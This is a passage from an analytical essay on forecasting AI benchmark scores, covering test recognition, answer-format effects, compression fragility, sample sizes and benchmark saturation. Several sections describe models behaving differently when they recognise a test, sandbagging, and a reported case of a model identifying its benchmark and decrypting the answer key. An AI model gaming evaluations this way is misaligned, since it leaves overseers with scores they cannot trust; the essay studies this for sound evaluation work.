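The third row weakens the second row's evidence that models behave better in a test. If believing they were in a test made models more careful, telling them the situation was real should have made them less careful, but it made them more careful. Perhaps any mention of consequences makes these models more cautious, in which case the effect of the framing is little evidence about recognition. The one significant correlation among the six measures is also hard to explain simply, because the models that were best at spotting tests were the least affected by the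 framing of harmful requests.

### Personality questionnaires

The number of questions, which is part of a test's format, seems to matter in personality questionnaires. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues reported that models' answers shifted towards socially desirable traits as the models saw more of the questions. A long series of questions about tidiness, worry and kindness is easier to recognise as a questionnaire than a single question about tidiness. People also describe themselves more favourably when they think someone is assessing them. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites this shift towards desirable answers in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and adds that it was stronger in newer models.

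Later scores only partly fit that trend. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average results on a five-point scale for three OpenAI models and for people.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
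| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 scores higher than the average person on conscientiousness and much lower on neuroticism. But only conscientiousness rose clearly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, and extraversion, which people usually consider desirable, fell. We also can't tell from the averages why the models give flattering answers. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and calm, so a model might describe itself that way even if it never recognised the questionnaire. A proper replication would involve asking current models the same questions one at a time and then in progressively larger sets.

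### Tests of conduct and tests of ability

Recognition should matter most in tests of conduct, which measure what a model chooses to do. A model that can hide a double booking can also choose not to, and recognising a test gives it a reason to behave well. But Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because, Heidari and colleagues report, the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator couldn't rely on the results.

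Recognising a test of ability can't give a model knowledge it lacks, such as the dose of a drug. The model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model that normally tries to answer correctly has little to change when it recognises an exam. The 500 veterinary questions will look like an exam to almost any model, as did the medical exams the team might use to forecast the score, so those earlier scores probably already include any small effect.

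An exception is when a model can use its recognition of a test to find the answers. Coleman described a case for Anthropic in 2026. It occurred on BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for obscure facts. After ordinary searches had failed, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was taking a test, worked out which one and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on two of 1,266 problems and tried on 16 others. This added at most 0.16 points to the score, which hardly matters to a forecast, but the gain could grow as models get better at finding answers this way.

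The two conditions for a failed forecast therefore tend to hold for different tests. Models easily recognise exam questions by their format, but recognition can do little to change their scores. In tests of conduct, recognition could change the score a lot, but the format is a less reliable guide to whether a model will notice the test. Training also matters. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training, a rise no one could have predicted from the test format.

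### Separating format from recognition

Devbunova tested each format in each context but recorded only a probe's output. To find out what changes the score, the veterinary team would have to repeat those tests and record what the model does.

It could take 200 appointment-book tasks that each offer a chance to hide a mistake and write every task in four versions. Two would arrive as a receptionist's hurried message and two as a numbered task with a fixed answer form. Within each pair, one version would contain the details of a working clinic, such as plausible names and a history of past bookings, and the other would contain signs of a test, such as a client called "Test User 3". The mistake and the permitted actions would stay the same. The results might look like this:

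| | Details of a real clinic | Signs of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist's message | 20% hidden | 8% hidden |
| Numbered task | 18% hidden | 6% hidden |

In this invented example, signs of a test lower the rate by 12 points in either format, while the format changes it by 2. With 400 answers on each side of a comparison, the standard error is a little over 2 points, so the 12-point difference would be clear, but the 2-point difference could be chance. If the 12-point difference were between the rows instead of the columns, the format would be responsible, and a forecaster could account for it before anyone wrote the tasks.

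The team would also need to check that the details had changed what the model recognised. It could ask the model in separate runs whether each version was a test, so that the question didn't affect the behaviour being measured. Reading the answer from the model's activations isn't yet a good substitute. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and none of the three kinds of tool they tried could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

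Telling the model that it is in a real clinic might not work either. On MMLU, the trained model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers. The rate was still 98.3% when Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was in deployment, but fell to 0.1% when they told it that this was not an evaluation. The second statement may have changed how the model classified the questions, or it may only have acted as an instruction to leave out the sign. The team should therefore change the details of the clinic and avoid any sentence that mentions tests.

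## Whether format effects carry over to new questions and new models

The corrected forecast of 80% for the veterinary test relied on the assumption that a gain measured on other questions would carry over to the new ones. Any correction for a format effect, meaning the change in a model's score when only the format changes, relies on the same assumption. A forecaster can measure an effect once and correct for it if it is stable, but there is no general correction if it changes with each model and each set of questions.

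It helps to split the effect for model *m* on question set *q* into four parts:

$$\delta_{mq} = \delta + a_m + b_q + c_{mq}$$

The average effect is δ. A forecaster can estimate the model's own tendency, *a*, from its earlier tests, and the question set's tendency, *b*, from other models' results on those questions. The last part, *c*, is specific to one model on one set of questions and can be measured only by running that model on those questions. A forecaster can therefore account for large values of *a* and *b*, but not for a large *c*. The veterinary team has no questions yet, so it can estimate *b* only if the type of question predicts it.

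### Effects that held across models

The type of question sometimes does predict the effect of the format. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models on eight benchmarks, both in a format where the model picks a lettered option and in the cloze format, where the prompt doesn't list the options.

| Benchmark | Lettered options | Cloze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
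| ARC, harder part | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% | +29.6 |
| ARC, easier part | 89.1% | 62.6% | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

The chance floor is the same in both columns, so guessing can't explain the differences. In the last three benchmarks, a model has to complete a text, such as a description of a man putting bread in a toaster. The others consist mostly of questions, some of which need the list of options. The direction of the difference was the same in nearly all the models. A forecaster who knew only that a test involves completing texts could have predicted that lettered options would lower the score.

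The same reasoning failed for individual questions. Lee and colleagues wrote rules for choosing a format from a question's grammar, labelled 200 questions per benchmark by those rules, and trained a small classifier on the labels to choose a format for each question. The classifier's choices lowered the average score on eight of nine benchmarks, compared with using each benchmark's better format throughout. The drop on OpenBookQA was 17 points. Some questions that looked like sentences to complete were better suited to lettered options.

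A classifier trained on the models' own results did much better. It raised scores on the three continuation benchmarks by 6 to 7 points on average, and labels from three models also helped most of the others. But all 22 models come from the same three families as those three, so the result wasn't tested on new families. The gains may also involve leakage, because Lee and colleagues describe the classifier's input as including the index of the correct answer. Suppose a model always picks "A" when a test's two options are lettered, and gets 53% right in the cloze format. A classifier given the correct answer could choose lettered options whenever that answer was A and cloze otherwise, which would raise the model's score to about 76% with no gain in knowledge. One small model, Qwen3 0.6B, did go from 53% to 81% on WinoGrande.

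Some effects also held across models from different developers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 items on five models.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting a user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
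| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On MMLU, every model scored 7 to 11 points higher with answer options than without them. Blind guessing accounts for about 6 of the average 9 points, according to the chance-floor formula. On BBQ, every model scored 3 to 9 points higher without options. On either benchmark, the effect measured on four of the models would have given a fair correction for the fifth. But applying the BBQ correction to MMLU would have increased the forecast error from 9 points to 14. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each difference may come from the scoring.

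### Predicting which formats are fragile

Test format can also affect how a model's score falls as the model deteriorates. Companies often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, either by removing some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by storing them less precisely. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, three of them real compression methods. They used 16 tasks, each in four formats: choosing among candidate answers, writing the bare answer, writing it in JSON (a strict layout that software can read), and writing it twice with a comma between.

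They describe the share of its original above-chance score that a model keeps as

$$c = e^{-nh}$$

where *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of that task in that format. Under random damage, *n* was typically 1.5 times as large for bare answers as for choosing, 2.5 times for JSON and 8 times for writing the answer twice. If the damage leaves a model with 90% of its score when it chooses, it should keep about 85% with bare answers, 77% in JSON and 43% when it writes the answer twice. The formats kept this order in 25 of 26 combinations of model and random damage, and in 19 of 21 with compression.

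Wang and Bagci made four preregistered attempts to predict the order of the formats from the undamaged model's confidence in what it had to write.

| What they measured in the undamaged model | Models with the right order |
|---|---|
| Its confidence in each decisive piece of the output | 3 of 7 |
| How strongly the format instruction favoured the output, plus its confidence in the answer | 4 of 6 |
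| Its confidence in the complete formatted answer | 2 of 8 |
| Its confidence in the first copy of the answer and the mark after it | 0 of 8 |

The first method failed mainly on JSON. It predicted that JSON would be the most fragile format because it has the most fixed characters to get right, but JSON ranked in the middle and writing the answer twice was the most fragile. Wang and Bagci had already seen the fragility results when they designed these predictors, which makes the predictors' failures more telling. They still can't explain the result, although they know roughly how the models failed. Most of the models' failures broke the required layout, and when a model failed at writing the answer twice, it could still give the bare answer correctly 69% of the time.

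Although these explanations failed, measured fragilities did help predict accuracy. The strength of the damage to each compressed model was estimated from four tasks and used to predict its accuracy on the other twelve. Fragilities measured only in other model families gave a typical error of about 12 points, compared with 20 or 21 when every ability was assumed to decline equally. The model's own fragilities were hardly better, at 11 or 12 points. Using only the effect of the format gave an error of about 17 points, so the task mattered as well.

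These results are about short answers. On longer work such as coding and multi-step reasoning, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position under two kinds of damage, fewer than the 12 that Wang and Bagci had required in advance. The short-answer results also measure how much of its score a model keeps when damaged. The veterinary team wants to predict an undamaged model's score, which a fragile format does not necessarily lower.

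### Effects that held within one model

In medical triage, the effect of multiple choice can reverse between two versions of the same model. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 60 patient descriptions. For each patient, the models had to recommend one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. They either picked a letter or answered freely, and the medical text was identical in both formats.

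| Model | Free text minus multiple choice, conversational descriptions | The same, structured descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +16.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.0 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.7 points | −5.0 points |

Each model's effect had the same direction for both styles of description, which suggests a stable tendency within the model, though the evidence is thin because only the two Gemma results for conversational descriptions were statistically significant. But a forecaster who applied the smaller Gemma's effect to the larger one would have been wrong by 27 points. In an earlier study of an asthma emergency, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose correctly in at most 24% of multiple-choice trials but in all free-text trials. Two Claude models showed no such drop on multiple choice.

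They also looked for the source of the effect inside the small models. Using software, they identified activation patterns that respond to medical content, and found that the patient's description triggered these patterns in much the same way in both formats. A probe applied to that part of the text detected whether the case was an emergency with an AUC of at least 0.95 in either format. Just before the model chose a letter, the medical patterns were inactive, and most of the measured influence on the choice came from patterns tied to the multiple-choice instructions. The format therefore seems to act mainly when the model converts its representation of the case into an answer.

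That could explain why the effect differs so much between models with similar medical knowledge. It's still a correlation, and the researchers may have missed other differences in how the models represent the case. They tried every order of the options, which rules out a simple preference for one letter as the cause. When recommendations differed between the two formats, they were usually only one level of care apart.

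The sycophancy result in Gringras's experiment also varies greatly between models. The open-ended version raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 32.9 points, Mistral Large 2 by 31.4, DeepSeek V3.2 by 16.4, Llama 4 Maverick by 14.3 and GPT-5.2 by only 2.9. Predicting each model's gain from the average of the other four gives a mean absolute error of 12.6 points, which is smaller than the 19.6 points from making no correction but still large. The format also changed the top scorer from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Opus 4.6 in the open-ended version.

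Gringras ran that experiment as an exploratory follow-up, with the design fixed beforehand. The preregistered hypotheses were about whether more elaborate harnesses change safety scores, whether the change differs between models and between benchmarks, and whether it grows with complexity. The main study had 60,112 scored answers from six models. Two of the three harnesses changed the overall score by less than a point. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, and the effects differed strongly between models and between benchmarks. Only one of four narrower predictions about single benchmarks came true: a harness in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer slightly reduced sycophancy.

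Map-reduce splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, usually without the answer options. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras then put the options back for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4.

GPTQ, a compression method that stores weights less precisely, also fits this group. The order in which tasks failed under GPTQ resembled the order under random damage to the same model. Between models, the correlation in this order was only 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for the two compression methods that remove weights.

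### An effect that vanished on new questions

Even within one model, an effect can disappear when the questions change. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible. In one set, a steel beam carries a load that may be large enough to make it collapse. Each problem asks for four quantities. Three don't depend on the load, but the fourth has no valid value if the beam has collapsed. In that case, a model that labels its whole reply "solved" or "cannot solve" must either accept an impossible problem or give up three good answers. Labeling each answer separately should help.

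Format effects at first seemed to carry over. Claude Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams with the ordinary label, 10 with instructions on when to decline, and 14 with a label for each answer. It never rejected a valid beam. Of the two increases, only the one from 3 to 10 was statistically significant.

Yang and Wang then compared the last two formats on 40 new beams and 40 new spinning disks, half of them impossible. With separate labels, Opus 5 again rejected four more beams but rejected three fewer disks, and GPT-6-Luna accepted nine impossible disks instead of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the same number of beams in both formats. A forecaster who expected separate labels to help would have been right in one of the four comparisons.

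The formal test used another version of the same problems, in which the prompt stated the physical limit and whether the load or speed exceeded it. Under a rule fixed in advance, separate labels had to raise the rejection rate by at least 0.20 overall, with a *p*-value below 0.05 and an increase in every model. The models rejected 79 of 80 impossible problems with one label and 80 of 80 with separate labels, a difference of 0.0125.

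That result provides little evidence about the format, because 79 of 80 answers were already correct and the largest possible increase was 0.0125. A difference of 0.20 would have required a starting score of 64 of 80 or lower. The mixed results without the stated limit are better evidence against a general effect, although they are small. Two of those models also had other problems, with GPT-6-Luna rejecting at least half of the valid disks and Gemini sometimes giving no answer.

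The effect was larger when Yang and Wang changed the request more, asking only whether the load or speed was possible. Opus 5 then rejected all 40 impossible designs, about twice as many as in full answers, and Gemini rejected all 20 of its impossible beams. Neither model rejected a valid design. GPT-6-Luna rejected 14 of 20 impossible designs, no more than it had with a single label, but it stopped rejecting valid disks. Asking only about possibility changes the question as well as the format, so a forecaster should probably treat it as a different test.

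Their explanation for the original effect also failed. If Opus 5 accepted impossible beams to keep its valid answers, it should have rejected fewer impossible beams as the number of valid answers grew. They predicted that rejections would fall by at least 30 percentage points, but rejections rose from 14 of 20 with no valid answers at stake to 18 of 20 with three.

### The sample a fair test needs

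Twenty questions are too few to detect a format effect of ordinary size. The usual test for paired answers counts only the questions that the model gets right in one format and wrong in the other. At least six of the 20 would have to change, all in the same direction, to give a *p*-value below 0.05, which is a difference of 30 percentage points.

For an effect of size δ, with a share *d* of questions changing from right to wrong or back, an 80% chance of detecting the effect in one model requires about

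$$N = \frac{7.84\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

questions in both formats. (The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the usual values for 5% significance and 80% power.) If a fifth of the questions change, a 10-point effect needs about 150 questions and a 5-point effect about 620. Gringras's calculation for unpaired answers is similar, with 500 per group detecting a drop of 5.8 points from a score of 90%.

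Testing more questions doesn't make up for having too few models. The five sycophancy effects have a standard deviation of 12.6 points. If effects in other models follow the same bell curve, the 95% range for a sixth model runs from −19 to +58 points, so the open-ended version could plausibly lower its score. With five models, that range extends 3.0 standard deviations either side of the average, compared with 2.4 for ten models and 2.1 for twenty. It can't fall below 1.96 however many models are tested, because part of the spread is real variation between models. Ten models therefore seem a sensible minimum, and they should come from different families. Wang and Bagci had four sizes of one model, so they rightly left out the whole family when predicting any of them.

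The same reasoning applies to question sets, since an effect measured on bias questions predicted the wrong direction of change on MMLU. A fair test would use about ten question sets, excluding the one where someone first noticed the effect. A small pilot should be used to check that scores are far enough from 0 and 100% to move by the predicted amount. Both formats should be run at the same time and, where possible, scored the same way. Results can vary between runs. With the ordinary label, Opus 5 rejected 1, 3 and 0 of the same 20 impossible beams in three separate runs.

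Testing ten models on ten sets of 620 questions in two formats requires 124,000 answers, about twice as many as in Gringras's main study. That is feasible for short questions, but agent tests like the appointment book would require building 6,200 tasks in two formats each. Forecasters will probably have to rely on much weaker evidence for agent tests.

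## Whether a benchmark's design predicts how long it stays difficult

The veterinary team will have spent a lot on its 500 questions and would like to use them for several years. Designers often predict that some feature of a test will keep it hard, even for models that nobody has built yet. They argue that models can't memorise private questions or find an open-ended answer by elimination, that experts write subtler questions than hired crowds or language models do, and that an interactive task has no fixed answer to learn.

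Some designers also judge a benchmark by the best models' scores at launch. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that these scores fall between 0.1% and 10%, and considers the benchmark dead if they are already at 80%. It credits Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, with a more extreme rule: write questions so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times better. A four-option multiple-choice exam can hardly follow either rule, because random guessing scores 25% on average.

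### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested several of these arguments on 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest it seems to allow. Their index compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, with the uncertainty in that gap. For a test of *n* questions,

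$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The index approaches 1 as the top scores bunch together. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The uncertainty is 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points, which gives an index of 0.22. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues count these as highly saturated.

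That count depends heavily on the formula's use of √*n* where the usual standard error has *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, but it makes 500 questions count as about 22. With the usual formula, MATH-500 would have an uncertainty of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which they would class as low. They found that switching formulas barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

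The index also doesn't distinguish an easy test from one on which models are stuck, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Majumdar applied the index to different kinds of task and found that the top scores on most writing benchmarks bunch together well below the maximum. On saturated mathematics benchmarks, the top scores are nearly perfect. He suggests that success in writing depends partly on things that aren't in the prompt, such as the reader's taste. A test whose top scores bunch together is useless for comparing the best models, even if it is still difficult.

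### Six hypotheses about design

Akhtar and colleagues wrote down six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English, 16 multilingual | More saturation in English, but those tests are older |
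| Human-written tests resist saturation better than synthetic or hybrid ones | Several kinds of authorship | Expert-curated tests did better at similar ages; synthetic ones are too new to judge |
| Closed-ended tests saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | All 60 | Weak trend with age; no clear effect of use once age is considered |
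| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |

A benchmark's age, number of questions and expert curation may predict how long it stays difficult. Privacy, answer format and templates didn't appear to predict this, either in these comparisons or in a regression that included all the properties.

The evidence on age is more mixed than the paper's conclusions suggest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age had a more consistent effect in the regression. But that model was fitted to the same 60 benchmarks it describes, so its close fit doesn't show that it could predict how long a new benchmark would stay difficult.

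It's also unclear why age would matter. Akhtar and colleagues favour exposure, meaning developers repeatedly optimise their models against a fixed target, though they acknowledge their data can't identify the cause. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the older tests for weaker models. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), which counts a test as saturated once any model reaches 80%, found that at least one family of models had reached that threshold on nearly every benchmark released before 2025. It allows for both explanations. They lead to different advice, because keeping a test private should help against exposure but not much if models have simply become more capable.

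The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If a test had sixteen times as many questions and the top models got the same scores, the uncertainty would halve. For MATH-500, that alone would lower the index from 0.92 to 0.71. More questions help a team tell close competitors apart without making the test harder.

The result on expert curation is the most encouraging one for the veterinary team, which already plans to have vets write the questions. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which may explain part of their higher saturation. Akhtar and colleagues say that age confounds the comparisons by language, authorship and answer format. But they also report that the two answer-format groups were balanced in age (*p* = 0.40), so that comparison may be sounder than they suggest.

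The result on private tests is weak evidence because it rests on only four private benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying saturation rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Even if privacy made a large difference, this comparison would probably miss it. Akhtar and colleagues are right that designers shouldn't rely on privacy alone, but the data don't show that keeping a test private is useless.

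Their advice to refresh benchmarks has a similar problem. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new questions over time, yet their indices were 0.99 and 0.77. Refreshing a test guards against memorised answers, but to separate better models, the new questions also have to be harder.

Tests with nearly the same format can also differ in how long they stay difficult. In Tau-bench, a model acts as a customer-service agent that has to follow a company's policies. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives Tau-bench's airline tasks a score of 0.48 for resistance to saturation and its telecom tasks only 0.11. It attributes the difference to the content: airline bookings and refunds involve many interacting constraints, while telecom problems follow procedures that a model can learn. That explanation came after the results, but the designers of the appointment-book test can check whether it applies to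 their test. A test that mostly follows a fixed booking procedure may not stay difficult for long, even if it separates current models well, as the telecom tasks did.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) has most of the usual protections. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, 76% of the questions require an exact answer instead of multiple choice, and the organisers kept a separate private set. They also rejected questions that leading models could already answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and reviewers narrowed these down to a public set of 2,500.

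The filter makes the launch scores a poor guide to how long the exam would stay hard. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%. The multiple-choice questions have at least five options, so someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank could expect to score up to 4.8%. Models could score lower than a guesser because the organisers kept multiple-choice questions on which models had done worse than chance. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The filter selected questions that were hard for the models of the time, and a better model might find many of them easy.

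The paper describes the exam as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" and says it is plausible that "models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE by the end of ...". The two claims are compatible, because an exam could be the last of its kind if more closed-ended tests would reveal little about the models that passed it.

Progress appears to have been slower than expected. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version in *Nature*, lists GPT-5 as the best model with 25.3%. The journal accepted it in late November 2025. The spread and uncertainty that Akhtar and colleagues report for the exam imply a top score of about 38% in their data, still short of 50%. But the word "plausible" is too vague for the forecast to be proven wrong. The forecast also didn't specify a harness, so a score of 50% with web search or other tools would not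 have settled whether it was right.

The *Nature* version drops the dated forecast and replaces "final" with "expert-level". Scores alone can't test the claim that the exam would be the last of its kind. That claim would be wrong if researchers later needed another broad, closed-ended academic exam to compare models.

Outsiders could use the private questions to check whether scores rose because developers had trained models on the public ones, but only if someone publishes scores on the private set. Scale AI, the data company that helped organise the exam, tests models on the public questions, and in March 2026 it was reporting no results for the private set.

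### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

FrontierMath Tier 4 also relies on expert authors and private problems. That design implies the problems should stay hard, but not for how long. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, well within the recommended range. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

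Tier 4 had 50 problems at launch and 43 after Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026, so the two scores come from different sets. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems as FrontierMath overall, and every faulty problem had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the launch score would have been at most 47% without the faults. So the correction can't explain most of the rise.

It was wrong to infer from the benchmark's design that it would stay difficult for a long time. Keeping problems private prevents models from memorising them, but it doesn't stop models from getting better at mathematics. The protections may still have kept the benchmark difficult for longer, but nobody knows how quickly models would have solved the same problems if they had been public.

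Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an expert-curated benchmark that has resisted saturation despite long exposure. But their entry cites both the original from 2019 and ARC-AGI-2 from 2025, and ARC Prize reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original. ARC-AGI may still seem difficult because its makers released harder puzzles under the same name.

ARC-AGI-3 also changed the format, from fixed puzzles to interactive games. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.5%. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% even on the Standard harness. The new format produced a very low first score, but the test stayed that hard for less than six months.

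### Forecasting the pace

Forecasters can instead start from the trend in scores. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. GPT-5.2 has since scored 33% on one of its problem sets, more than twice the forecast, though the size of the error is uncertain because problem sets can differ in difficulty. The panel underestimated progress, whereas Phan and colleagues had overestimated it. Using trends therefore doesn't remove the main source of error, but it gives a number and a date that others can check.

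A rough calculation shows how much the pace matters. The log-odds of a score *g* are

$$\ln\frac{g}{1-g}$$

In the one-parameter model, if all questions are equally difficult, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by the same amount as the AI model's ability. The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.0% for o1, the best model tested on the full exam at launch, to 25.3% for GPT-5, a log-odds gain of about 1.4 in less than a year. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months is a gain of about 6.6, part of which may come from the correction.

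Suppose the veterinary team considers its test finished when a model scores 90%. The team could start with questions on which a current model scores 50%, or with much harder ones on which it scores 29%, meaning it can answer only 5% without guessing. Corrected for the expected gain from guessing, the times to reach 90% would be as follows.

| First score | Log-odds rise by 2 a year | Log-odds rise by 6 a year |
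|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 months | 5 months |
| 29% | 29 months | 10 months |

At either pace, the harder questions would nearly double how long the test stays difficult. But the easier test would stay difficult longer at the slow pace than the harder one at the fast pace. Real questions vary in difficulty, which would lengthen these times, and models may gain more from the answer options than they would by guessing blindly. A team that wants to predict when a test will stop being difficult should therefore record both the pace it assumes and the first score it expects, so that it can later tell which was wrong.
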